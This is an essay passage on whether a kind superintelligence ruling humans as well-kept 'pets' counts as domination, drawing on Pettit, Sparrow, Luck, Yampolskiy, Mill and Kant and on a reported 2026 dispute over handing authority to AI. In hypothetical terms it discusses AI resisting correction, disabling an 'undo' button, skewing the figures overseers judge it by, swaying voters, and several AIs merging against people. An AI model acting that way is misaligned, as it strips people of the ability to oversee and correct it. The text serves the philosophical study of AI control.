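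Pettit says that the master *dominates* the slave. Domination is being subject to a power that can interfere in one's choices at will, whether or not it does. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Pettit's three conditions. One agent dominates another to the extent that

1. it is able to interfere,
2. it can do so arbitrarily, and
3. the interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

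Interference is arbitrary in this sense if whoever interferes can decide as they please, and nothing forces them to respect what the people affected think is in their own interests. It need not be random or unreasonable. Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", meaning that the people affected have no control over the interference.

*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) retells one of Pettit's examples, in which a drinker gives a friend the key to the alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only at a day's notice. If the drinker demands the key at once and the friend refuses, the friend is interfering, but on the drinker's own terms, so this is not domination. It would be domination if the friend kept the key out of irritation, or because the friend had decided the drinker was better off without it.

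Citizens can't control every government decision that closely, so Pettit asks instead that they be able to contest decisions effectively and in public. They can vote, protest and go to court, and if the government ignores all of this, they can resist or even overthrow it. If they could contest decisions only because the government let them, it would still dominate them.

Pettit also has a rough check, the *eyeball test*. People pass if they can look one another in the eye with no reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) uses the test to decide how much protection is enough, since nobody can have total protection.

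### The argument step by step

Sparrow applies this theory to a superintelligence that wishes people well. His argument can be set out in seven steps.

1. A superintelligence could interfere in almost any human choice, and people could not stop it.
2. A kind superintelligence would not want to act against people's interests, but it would still be able to.
3. Whoever can interfere in other people's choices, when those people have no effective way to resist, dominates them.
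4. So even a kind superintelligence would dominate people.
5. Nobody is free while something dominates them.
6. People have strong reason to want to be free.
7. So people have strong reason not to create a superintelligence, even a kind one.

Sparrow takes step 1 from the literature on AI risk and doesn't argue for it. But the people he criticises can hardly reject it. They want a superintelligence to be friendly because they expect nobody could overrule an unfriendly one.

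Sparrow argues that a free people's government must do more than ask them what they want, listen to their debates and carry out the result, as a friendly AI might. It must be "hostage to reason", meaning that citizens can check its power if its reasons don't convince them. The Minds of the Culture listen well and usually carry out what people vote for, but no human could do anything if they stopped. By Sparrow's standard, the Culture's people are therefore pets everywhere, not just on the starships where Banks used the word for them.

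Sparrow also expects people to behave like pets. They would have a strong incentive to please the AI, as cats and dogs please whoever feeds them, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about its reaction. This part of the argument depends on people knowing about the AI. Most people under Tegmark's protector god aren't sure that it exists, so they have little reason to flatter it. They could look everyone they met in the eye and pass Pettit's test, even though the god meets his three conditions for dominating them. The test works only when people know who has power over them.

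### Two people with the same life

Suppose Mara and Tomas live in neighbouring towns, each with its own AI caretaker. They have similar houses, good health and work they enjoy, and neither AI has interfered with them in thirty years. In Mara's town, an elected council can overturn anything the AI decides, and the AI can't prevent this. In Tomas's town, the AI considers every complaint and has always given way so far, but nothing forces it to.

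| Theory | What freedom requires | Is Mara free? | Is Tomas free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative liberty | Nobody obstructs you | Yes | Yes |
| Positive liberty | You are master of your own desires | Yes, if she is | Yes, if he is |
| Republican liberty | Nobody has uncontrolled power to obstruct you | Yes, if she and her neighbours control the council | No |

A supporter of negative liberty can also take future risks into account. Let $w$ be the probability that an AI will come to want to interfere, and $b$ the probability that people could block it if it did. Then

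$$P(\text{interference}) = w(1-b)$$

A kinder AI has a lower $w$, while better institutions raise $b$. Someone who cares only about interference will look at the product and won't mind whether kindness or institutions keep it low. Lovett and Pettit care about $b$, because they want people to be protected whatever the powerful party wants, however unlikely it is to want anything bad.

The two views can therefore rank the towns in opposite order. Suppose Tomas's AI is extremely kind, with $w$ at one in a million, but he could never block it. Mara's AI is less reliable, with $w$ at one in a thousand, but her council would block it 99% of the time. Her risk of interference is one in 100,000, ten times his, yet republicans still say that she is free and he isn't.

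### Could a pet with a good owner be free?

Many people would rather have Tomas's odds than Mara's council. Republican philosophers try to change their minds by pointing to how dependence affects behaviour. Pettit describes someone who lavishes praise on a bad-tempered partner to avoid a quarrel. This person isn't living freely, even though nobody has interfered.

A defender of negative liberty can accept the example and explain it differently. If you must flatter your partner to be left in peace, you have already lost the option of being both honest and left in peace. But if Tomas's AI would treat him just as well when he was rude to it, he has lost no such option. This reply becomes more convincing as the AI's kindness becomes more certain.

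Sparrow suspects that negative liberty appeals to people who write about friendly AI partly because some of them get funding from technology companies and their founders, who already have great power over their users. That may help explain why the idea is popular, but it is no reason to think the idea is false.

Republican theory is also of limited use for ranking caretakers. Lovett and Pettit write that the subject of a kindly master may be better off than the subject of a cruel one, but suffers domination in the same sense. So the theory, like Sienicki and Sienicki's strict test, puts Tegmark's gatekeeper in the same class as his zookeeper, since either could do whatever it liked to anyone. A republican who prefers the gatekeeper has to appeal to something other than freedom from domination, such as how well people live or how much they decide in practice.

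### An AI that cannot want to do harm

Sparrow admits that an AI designed so that it could never want to harm people would stretch republican ideas to their limits. He answers that a guarantee that the AI *will* never turn on people isn't enough, because it still could if it wanted to, and that it would have to be *unable* to want to.

Sparrow then doubts that such an AI is possible. A mind with fixed limits on its desires might not count as a real agent, and people probably couldn't impose those limits on a superintelligence anyway. Fixing its motives would also make any mistake in its idea of what is good for people permanent.

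The first of these doubts is weak. Luck points out that you probably can't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops you from being an agent. Pettit's theory also seems to allow such limits. In an essay that Simpson cites, Pettit accepts that a check inside someone's mind can prevent domination if it disables them as a phobia does. For example, a man with a paralysing fear of heights can't follow you up a ladder even if he wants to.

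But an AI that could not harm Tomas might still move him to a healthier town against his will. Pettit counts this as domination, because the AI would be putting its own view of Tomas's interests above Tomas's view. To avoid dominating him, the AI would have to be unable to overrule him even for his own good. If it could not overrule anyone, it would no longer hold decisive power, so this would not be a caretaker outcome.

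Hamilton discusses a bolder reply by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms have no will and so can't dominate anybody. Replacing officials with algorithms would also protect people from the officials' moods and prejudices. The argument is plausible for a program that works out tax bills by fixed rules, but much less so for a superintelligence that makes its own plans. Sparks and Jayaram add the condition that citizens must be able to challenge the results, because otherwise the program may simply pass on the will of its makers.

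### Luck's comparison with God

Luck replies to Sparrow by putting God in the AI's place. A perfectly good God could interfere in anything, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. If Sparrow is right, people should want God not to exist. Luck thinks anyone who would like there to be a God, whether or not they believe in one, must reject a premise of Sparrow's argument.

Luck rejects the premise that people should want unlimited freedom. He imagines a future in which humans have a loyal AI that can't act against their interests. They grow decadent and fearful, and set out to destroy or dominate every other civilisation in the galaxy. In a second version, the AI can overrule them, and it stops them. The second AI dominates humanity, but Luck thinks its future is clearly better. He concludes that people should want *optimal* freedom, which is as much as they can have while something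 is still able to stop them for the right reasons.

He finds support in family life. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should dominate their children to some extent, because removing that power would also deprive children of intimacy and adequate care.

The comparison with God will not persuade everyone, since some atheists say they are glad there is no such ruler. More importantly, Sparrow's conclusion is about what people should build, and nobody is deciding whether to create God. In the story about the galaxy, an AI that could only prevent atrocities would have been enough, so the story does not justify a caretaker. Parents lose most of their power when their children grow up, and Luck accepts that adults are not in a child's position.

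Luck has still shown that freedom from domination is one good among others and that something else can outweigh it. This doesn't refute the seven steps, because step 6 is only the claim that people have a strong reason to want freedom. Luck doesn't claim that a friendly superintelligence would be good, and says he isn't particularly confident that it would be the right kind of ruler.

### Does every society fail the test?

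Simpson makes a deeper objection, arguing that Pettit's kind of freedom is impossible for anyone. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, but none alone. If one is hostile and the others are kind, the slave depends on the goodwill of the kind ones. If all three are kind, he is safer, but he still does what he wants only because they all choose to leave him alone. Simpson argues that if one kind master's goodwill doesn't make a slave free, the goodwill of three can't either.

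He also gives a realistic version, in which a Dalit man, from the group that India's caste system treated as "untouchable", draws water from a well that higher castes also use. He could defend himself against one attacker but not several. Even if every villager has sincerely rejected caste, only their own consciences stop them from joining together against him. Everyone, including kings and generals, is in his position to some degree.

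Pettit can't easily remove this danger, because he relies on the people's power to resist the government. A people strong enough to restrain a state is also strong enough to crush any individual. If this amounts to domination, every society in history fails Sparrow's standard, so failing it is no special objection to a caretaker.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny, who has raised similar problems for republicans, suggests a test they could use in their defence, though he doesn't endorse it. An agent dominates you if the agent would interfere with you if it wanted to, with everybody else's wishes held fixed as far as possible. None of the three kind masters could interfere alone, so by this test none dominates the slave. Simpson objects that republicans can't rely on this test. They credit the people with a power to resist that the people would have only by acting together, so they must credit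 the masters with such a power too.

Lovett and Pettit reject Simpson's argument. They distinguish the people from an organised agent such as a company or a state, which has an enduring will and can pursue its purposes in many situations. They see the people as more like customers who join a boycott and act together for one limited purpose.

Whoever wins that dispute, a superintelligence differs from a crowd of neighbours. It has an enduring will and needs no one's help, so it fails Kolodny's test on its own. A mob has to recruit its members, and each of them can refuse. If each of Simpson's three masters had an independent 10% chance of turning hostile, the chance that at least two did so would be

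$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

or 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single master who could act alone. Hostility spreads from person to person, so real mobs are more dangerous than this suggests. Strict republicans can't use the calculation at all, because they say that likelihood doesn't matter. But for anyone less strict, it is a reason to worry more about one all-powerful ruler than about millions of people who are each fairly weak.

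Simpson concludes that free societies depend on their citizens' virtue. A defender of the caretaker outcome might ask why people shouldn't also depend on an AI's virtue. One reason is that citizens depend on one another, while a superintelligence would not need anything from them.

### Yampolskiy's dilemma

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks people must choose between being in charge and being looked after. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under *implicit* control, it waits for a safe place. Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it stops at a gym without being told to, because it thinks the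 passenger would benefit from a workout.

As the car needs fewer good instructions from its passenger, the passenger also decides less. Yampolskiy argues that leaving humans in control of a powerful AI is unsafe because they could give it contradictory or malicious orders. Giving the AI control takes it away from humans. He concludes that "neither option provides control and safety". In the publisher's announcement of his later book, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, he says that humanity can become like babies, "taken care of but not in control", or can reject the guardian and stay free.

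The dilemma arises partly because Yampolskiy defines safety so strictly. He holds that partial safety doesn't count when human survival is at stake. By that standard, human control of nuclear weapons isn't safe either, and no arrangement would pass. If safety and control come in degrees, people can ask how much of each they could have. Yampolskiy allows for this in the same announcement when he suggests that people might give up some of an AI's capability in return for some control.

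He also claims that less intelligent agents can never permanently control more intelligent ones. Much of his evidence concerns limits on proof, such as the impossibility of testing complex software completely. These limits show that nobody can *guarantee* control of a superintelligence, but not that every attempt would fail.

### Can people share control?

One way to avoid Sparrow's objection would be to join humans and AI in a single mind. Yampolskiy rejects this because the human part would become a bottleneck as the AI improved, and the combined system would eventually stop using it. He is more hopeful about collections of narrow AIs, each very capable at one kind of task, which might leave people in partial control. This would also avoid the objection if none of the AIs could overrule people, but it would not include the general superintelligence that a caretaker would have to be.

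Another possibility is to give a superintelligence only limited authority. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers an AI with one defined job, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Human institutions run everything else, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must renew its mandate at regular intervals. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

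Even so, this arrangement has structural failures on four of Rost's six tests of good government. Better institutions might fix two of them, the AI's tendency to take on more work and the danger of relying on a single system. Rost thinks the other two, legitimacy and freedom from domination, would require new political theory.

Contesting a decision requires some ability to judge it. A parliament can control a central bank because it can see the inflation figures, question the bank's governor and appoint a new one. If an AI vastly more intelligent than the legislators ran the bank, they might not understand its explanations, and it could shape the figures they used to judge it. The checks would then fail together, even though the law still provided for all of them. Legislators who saw the AI doing well might also vote to give it one job after another. Each vote would be democratic, but whether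 consent could make the eventual result legitimate is a separate question.

Mara's town has the same problem. Her council is supposed to be able to overturn the AI's decisions even when the AI objects. Rost sees three ways to get a superintelligence to accept correction. It might want to, its design might make resistance impossible, or it might not be capable enough to resist. Nobody has demonstrated such a design at that level of ability, and an AI too weak to resist isn't really a superintelligence. That leaves an AI that obeys the council by choice, and by Sparrow's reasoning Mara would then be no freer than Tomas.

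The remaining option is to have several superintelligences that check one another. Rost thinks this might help with domination but leaves it for separate study, while Yampolskiy says that multiple AIs are harder to make safe than one. If no AI could override humans without help from the others, each would pass Kolodny's test. But people, like Simpson's slave with three masters, would have to hope that the AIs never agreed to act against them. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems merge. Divided control would make people more secure if they held some of the power themselves, for instance over the electricity supply, so that the AIs needed their cooperation.

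Yampolskiy wants any decision to put AI in charge to come with an "undo" button. If people could press it and no AI could stop them, Sparrow's objection would be much weaker, because people could overthrow their ruler. But a superintelligence that people can't control could presumably disable the button.

### When should people accept being pets?

Luck compares developing AI to boarding a plane. People fly even though planes sometimes crash, because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was that hijackers would release them after a few traumatic days, they would stay home whatever the odds of a crash. Similarly, people have reason not to build superintelligence if the best result it can bring is life as a pet, and that result is bad. Luck adds that this assumes the other options are no worse, since passengers escaping a burning city might board anyway.

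Sparrow, too, allows that there may be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he doesn't say what they are. Presumably one would be if the only alternative were extinction. He still insists that people should regard the prospect as a threat, and should not let the promise of enormous benefits hide that they would be giving up their freedom.

Sparrow concludes that working out how to make AI friendly is a distraction. He says he can't judge how likely superintelligence is, but that if the risk is real, concern for freedom gives us strong reason to halt any research that might lead to it. He suggests the world should treat such research much as it treats work on chemical and biological weapons. "Distraction" seems too strong, because a halt might fail, and people living under a superintelligence would then have good reason to want a kind one.

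## Handing over power by choice: the 2026 dispute and the problem of consent

The slave in republican theory never chose his master. If people freely gave power to a superintelligence, many would think better of its rule than if it had seized power, even though it could interfere with them just as much. In November 2026, leaders of the biggest AI companies argued in public about whether humanity should ever make such a *handover*, their term for deliberately letting AI decide the direction of society.

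### What Axios reported

Two weeks before the argument made headlines, *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) described a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the large companies. He expected a superintelligence to rule everyone and hoped it would be kind. He didn't prefer this future, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, and he saw no alternative for humanity once it arrived. He said this was "still much better" than his greatest fear, that everybody might die.

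That is the least-bad judgement stated plainly by someone who is helping to create the choice. Teslo had just moved to San Francisco and found that many people there count rule by a benevolent AI among the better outcomes. Teslo could not see what role the consent of most of humanity would play.

On 25 November, the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. The article, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), cited people familiar with discussions inside the company. These employees reportedly reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control is irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, arguing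 that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

The sources are anonymous, and nobody says how many employees hold this view. The article opens by calling it "a common view inside Anthropic", which is a stronger claim than saying some employees hold it. Mills also mentions an old company slide, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

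Executives at other companies had already criticized the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". In the same post, quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he said that a future with more agency for everyone is possible but would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future is "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Elon Musk, who once compared future humans to house cats, now says they will be "like pet Labradors".

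Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the belief in a coming handover of power to AI the "silent consensus". He told a Harvard audience in October that people share this belief because they think the handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball thinks these people have a poor record, because if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. But he said he could be wrong, for instance if companies run entirely by AI began to beat human competitors.

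### Governing society or completing a task

Anthropic told Axios that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often publicly advocated human control, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei responded on X the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He argued that people should not trade self-determination for efficiency even if that claim were true, and he thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

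Amodei then distinguished governing society from completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks letting AI do whole tasks will save many lives, but he might limit how independently AI builds its own successors, slow some uses to protect jobs, and treat AI's work on alignment with caution. People may also want to keep doing some things themselves even if AI does them better. He added that his rivals sell the same kind of automation while repeating slogans about human control.

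Axios stood by its report. A spokesperson said that the report "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

The distinction is clear for a self-driving car but much less clear for some of Mills's other cases. In 2024 Amodei predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to humans, which is a manager's power. In an essay that year he described one possible economy, in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That looks a good deal like governing, since governments spend much of their time deciding who gets what. But he has also said there will be many cases in which humans should stay in charge even if they decide worse.

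Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. Williams (2026) rejects it in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, posted on 5 December. Williams considers it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The denial and the Axios report could both be accurate, because the report's main new claim was about employees.

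Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* raises a different objection, that a legitimate process would begin by asking people whether they want the technology at all, and nobody has held that vote. It also quotes Amodei saying in February that he would not yet give representative governments a role in shaping the document that guides Claude's values, because legislating is so slow. This is uncomfortably close to the argument about speed that he rejects when autocrats make it. But by September he was suggesting that a group of elected governments might jointly oversee companies like his.

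### The promises of 30 November

Five days after the Axios report, OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control. That position rules out even a kind caretaker. The company also proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, because even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

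On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree on one principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plan for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which would cover people's ability to notice when AI is going wrong and step in, openness about risks, independent checks, and public benefit. Burnham hopes the G20 group of large economies will sign it in November 2027. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that the American president, Donald Trump, has dismissed international guardrails and written that AI needs only a strong and smart president.

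Mowshowitz replied on 4 December that opposing a handover is not a plan. Apart from not building superintelligence, he says, every alternative he knows of is either worse or likely to break down. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to have trustworthy AIs monitor the others and stay ahead of them. This would need a cap on the speed of progress, which nobody knows how to set. If Mowshowitz is right, a company that promises human control while building superintelligence may still end up handing over power without having asked anyone.

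Open support for a handover is easier to find among writers. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people had determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned. He doesn't say in that passage who would have to be satisfied.

### What consent would need

In medicine, a patient's consent to an operation counts only if she knows roughly what it involves, nobody has tricked or pressured her, she could have chosen otherwise, and she can change her mind before the surgeon starts. Each of these conditions would be hard to meet in a handover of power to AI.

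Patients don't understand surgery in detail, so they rely on a surgeon's results with earlier patients and on regulators who can stop bad surgeons from working. A superintelligence would have no comparable record, and its good behaviour while it lacked power would be little evidence of how it would behave once it had it. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. An honest government that put a handover to a vote today would have to tell voters that this evidence is missing.

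Voters would also need advice from someone other than the AI seeking power. When a client makes a large gift to her solicitor, or a patient to his doctor, English courts presume that the recipient used undue influence. A common way to rebut this is to show that the giver took independent advice. A superintelligence asking for power would be both adviser and recipient, and it could sway voters without lying by choosing which true facts to mention. Many of Claude's users already accept its answer on whether to text someone. By the time of a handover, people might have few other sources of advice on the much harder question of whether to give up power.

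The need for a real alternative is the biggest problem for the least-bad argument. A patient with gangrene may have no better option than letting a surgeon remove her leg, and her consent is still valid. Someone who gives his wallet to a mugger also picks the better of two bad options, but the mugger has no right to the wallet because he, unlike the surgeon, created the danger. The employee Teslo met works in the industry creating the danger that a caretaker would save people from. If that industry offered the caretaker, it would be closer to the mugger, although a government that had tried to prevent the danger might be closer to the surgeon.

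Thomas Hobbes would have disagreed, because he thought that a promise of obedience binds people even if they make it to a conqueror to save their lives. Few people now accept this. Accepting a caretaker can be sensible when the only alternative is death, but it doesn't give the caretaker a right to rule.

### Mill and the way back

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that an agreement to sell oneself into slavery is void, however freely someone makes it. He thinks society should generally let people dispose of their own lives, out of respect for their freedom to choose. But a person who sells himself into slavery gives up every later choice in a single act, and so destroys the reason for leaving the decision to him. Mill concludes that freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free".

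His reasoning doesn't depend on the master being cruel, so it applies to a kind AI too. It applies less neatly to private life, because people under a caretaker might keep most of their everyday choices. But an electorate that approved a permanent handover would use one vote to make all later votes pointless.

There is also a practical reason to want a way back, the same as the reason for Mara's council. If people are 95% sure that the AI will rule well, an exit that works 80% of the time reduces their risk of being stuck with a bad ruler from 5% to 1%. But a bad ruler is the most likely to hide its faults and block the exit. If the exit then works only 10% of the time, the risk is still 4.5%.

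Defenders of a handover can answer that people give up decisions all the time without becoming anyone's pets. Airline passengers don't vote on the route, and parliaments let central banks set interest rates. Deciding whom to trust is a use of agency, and someone who inspected every bridge before crossing it would have little time for anything else. People also sensibly limit their own future choices, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens.

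Mill accepted much of this. He wrote in the same passage that ordinary life constantly requires people to agree to limits on their freedom. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he excused a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, provided that the dictator used all of that power to remove obstacles to the nation's freedom. But he rejected a good despot as a lasting arrangement. He asked what sort of people could develop under a ruler of "superhuman mental activity" who managed everything well and left them nothing to decide.

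A limited handover, like the renewable mandate Rost considers, could therefore pass where a permanent one fails. But a country that let an AI run its hospitals for five years would have to keep enough human managers and doctors in practice to take over again, because a right to withdraw is little use if withdrawing would kill the patients. Minsky made the same point about unplugging a computer that runs the economy.

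This would be a real exercise of agency, but it would not produce a caretaker outcome, because humans would still hold decisive power. The danger is that nobody ever votes to withdraw. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but the organisations that bet on AI have done best and keep giving more of themselves to it. A series of limited handovers could then have the same result as an unplanned loss of control.

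### People who refuse and people not yet born

If 90% of the world's eight billion people wanted a handover, 800 million would still not want it. Democracies constantly overrule minorities, but the losers can campaign and win the next election, whereas a permanent handover would give them no later chance to reverse the decision. Requiring unanimity would be an impossible standard, since one person could then block the handover for everyone else.

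The AI could let the 800 million live apart, without its medicine or advice, but any reserve it set aside for them would still be under its power. Surgery is different, because one patient can refuse an operation without affecting whether the next patient has one.

Hardly anyone has signed a contract with the country they were born in, so a defender of the handover might say that states are no better. This lack of an original agreement is why people usually justify states by pointing to elections, courts and rights. After a handover, these would have only as much power as the AI allowed them.

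Children born later raise a harder problem, because nobody can ask for their consent. In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant considered the similar case of a church assembly that swears to keep its creed unchanged so that it can remain the people's guardian forever. Kant thought such a contract void even if the highest authorities ratified it, because one age can't bind the next in a way that stops it from extending its knowledge and correcting its errors.

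Every generation makes some irreversible choices for its successors, such as letting a species die out. Refusing a handover could be one of them, if it meant people went on dying of diseases an AI could have cured. But later generations can usually still decide how to respond to what they inherit. A permanent handover would take away that ability.

The AI might ask each new generation whether it wanted the arrangement to continue. This would partly answer Kant's objection, but the people responding would have grown up in the AI's care.

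### Wishes that adapt

The economist Amartya Sen drew attention to a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, so Sen did not take their answers as evidence that they were healthy. People who have learned to expect very little may report few problems even when they are badly off.

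The philosopher Jon Elster called this kind of change *adaptive preference formation* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People under a caretaker might stop wanting to govern themselves because they couldn't. They would be sincere in saying they were happy to leave everything to the AI, but that would be poor evidence that the arrangement was good.

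Dismissing all contentment this way would be insulting. Many people who lose the use of their legs come to value their new lives highly, and they can reasonably resent being told they are deceiving themselves. Elster's discussion suggests a way to tell the cases apart. If someone is free to do a thing and still doesn't want to, they can't be rejecting it merely because it is out of reach. A caretaker could give people real control and see whether they gave it back. The right to withdraw would then both protect people and help show whether their consent meant anything. Even this test could mislead, since people who had never governed themselves might give control back because they were afraid to try.

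Kant thought guardians encourage this fear. In the 1784 essay he compares people to domestic animals whose keepers first make them stupid, then stop them from taking a step outside the walking-frame, and finally show them how dangerous it is to walk alone. He adds that the danger is not so great, because they would learn to walk after a few falls. A superintelligence could point to worse dangers than Kant had in mind, and some of them might be real.

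In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, Kant called a paternal government the greatest despotism imaginable. He meant a government that treats its subjects kindly, but as children who can't tell what is good for them and must wait to be told how they ought to be happy. Tegmark's benevolent dictator avoids part of this objection because its sectors let people pursue different ideas of happiness, but it still decides which ideas are available.

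Alexis de Tocqueville feared that people would choose such a government. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined a huge protective power that is "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". He wrote that it would be like a parent if it prepared people for adulthood, but it tries to keep them in childhood permanently. Hinton's AI mother would avoid this charge only if it helped people grow.

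Tocqueville didn't think elections would solve the problem. The citizens he describes put up with guardians because they chose them themselves. They leave their dependence just long enough to pick a master and then return to it. He doubted that people who had lost the habit of governing themselves could choose well who should govern them. This is a serious worry about asking each generation to renew its consent.

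### The ethics of keeping pets

Real pets never agreed to live with people, and philosophers disagree about whether keeping them is wrong. The American legal scholar Gary Francione thinks it is, even when the owner is loving, because pets are legally property and people bred them to depend on humans for everything, including when they eat and whether they go outside. He has shared his home with rescued dogs and believes people must look after the pets that already exist, but he would stop breeding more. He and his co-author Anna Charlton have written that if only two dogs remained and every puppy was sure of a good home, they still would not let the dogs breed.

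An AI that copied this policy would care for everyone alive and let humanity end with them. That would be a terrible policy for humans, who can live without a keeper and mostly want descendants. Francione's objection to creating dependent beings makes more sense as a reason against making humans dependent in the first place. People who accepted it would refuse to hand over power while they could still manage on their own.

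In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that dependence is not degrading and that domesticated animals should be citizens of the society they share with humans. Everyone depends on others at some time, and people with severe intellectual disabilities are citizens even if they need help to express what they want. A dog shows where it wants to go and whom it wants to be with, and people who know it well can interpret these wishes and represent them when a community makes its rules. Citizenship would give animals protection, medical care and a secure right to live where they do.

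Humans could do far better than dogs under such a scheme, because they can say what they want. AI advocates could represent them in decisions they couldn't follow. But a dog's advocates would work within laws and courts that its owner doesn't control. If one superintelligence controlled the advocates, the courts and the police, it could withdraw a human's citizenship at will.

Donaldson and Kymlicka also accept that domestication was originally unjust. They offer citizenship as a remedy for animals that people have already made dependent, so their theory gives independent beings no reason to become dependent. They and Francione largely agree about creating dependence but disagree about what a keeper owes afterwards. Humans already living under a caretaker would have good reason to hope that it accepted the view in *Zoopolis*.

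## How the outcome compares with extinction and mass suffering

The claim that the caretaker outcome is the least bad rests on the idea that people who never agreed to a caretaker might still be glad of one if the alternative was extinction. The claim ranks four futures from best to worst: a flourishing humanity in control of its own future, the caretaker outcome, extinction, and astronomical suffering.

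### Who accepts the ranking

Individual researchers mostly defend one step of this ranking at a time. Minsky thought humans would be lucky to become pets, so he presumably expected something worse otherwise. Shulman argues that people care more about their families' survival than about who controls distant galaxies, which puts the caretaker outcome well above extinction. Nesov defends the step above that, because he would rather humans wait than settle for comfort without power. Writers on suffering risks defend the last step, that some futures would be worse than an empty universe.

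An anonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong gives humanity about a one in six chance of avoiding doom if anybody builds superintelligence, with "humans as house pets" making up nearly all of that chance. The commenter calls this the best possible result of building it. Another anonymous commenter expects owners "of varying quality" who would probably breed people to be more pleasing, and says this doesn't sound like success. Both favour not building superintelligence. Their comments show that some people hold the view, but not how many, and contain little argument for the odds.

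The first writer also departs from the ranking in one case: they would choose extinction over a superintelligence that obeyed today's rich and powerful. So the second place in the ranking may depend on who the caretaker is, since someone who prefers life under a kind machine to death can still prefer death to life under certain humans who command the machine.

Critics dispute different parts of this ranking. Hinton calls an AI mother the only good outcome, which would put the caretaker first. Krook thinks nothing can make up for lost autonomy, so he would rank the caretaker much lower. Soares considers second and third place almost tied because both lose nearly all of the cosmic endowment.

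Some people also reject the idea that survival justifies any sacrifice. A columnist in Khaleej Times imagines that enslaving most of humankind for several centuries would make extinction much less likely. The columnist argues that the philosopher Toby Ord's priorities would require this, and refuses to accept it. The caretaker outcome differs in two ways. Humans kept as pets would live in comfort instead of suffering, but their descendants would never go free, as the slaves' descendants would. A person could therefore consistently accept either outcome and reject the other.

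### What the surveys leave out

No survey seems to have asked people to rank these four futures. Surveys usually combine two of them in one question. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%.

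Two people could both answer 25% when one expects nearly everyone to die and the other expects nearly everyone to live as a well-kept pet. The attendees' comments suggest that something like this happened. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was fairly likely and might not make the future bad. Another counted disempowerment only if few or none of humanity's values survived, so that person's estimate might not have included a kind caretaker. The group was also unrepresentative, and one critic guessed that the invited circle accounted for about 30% of thinking on the subject.

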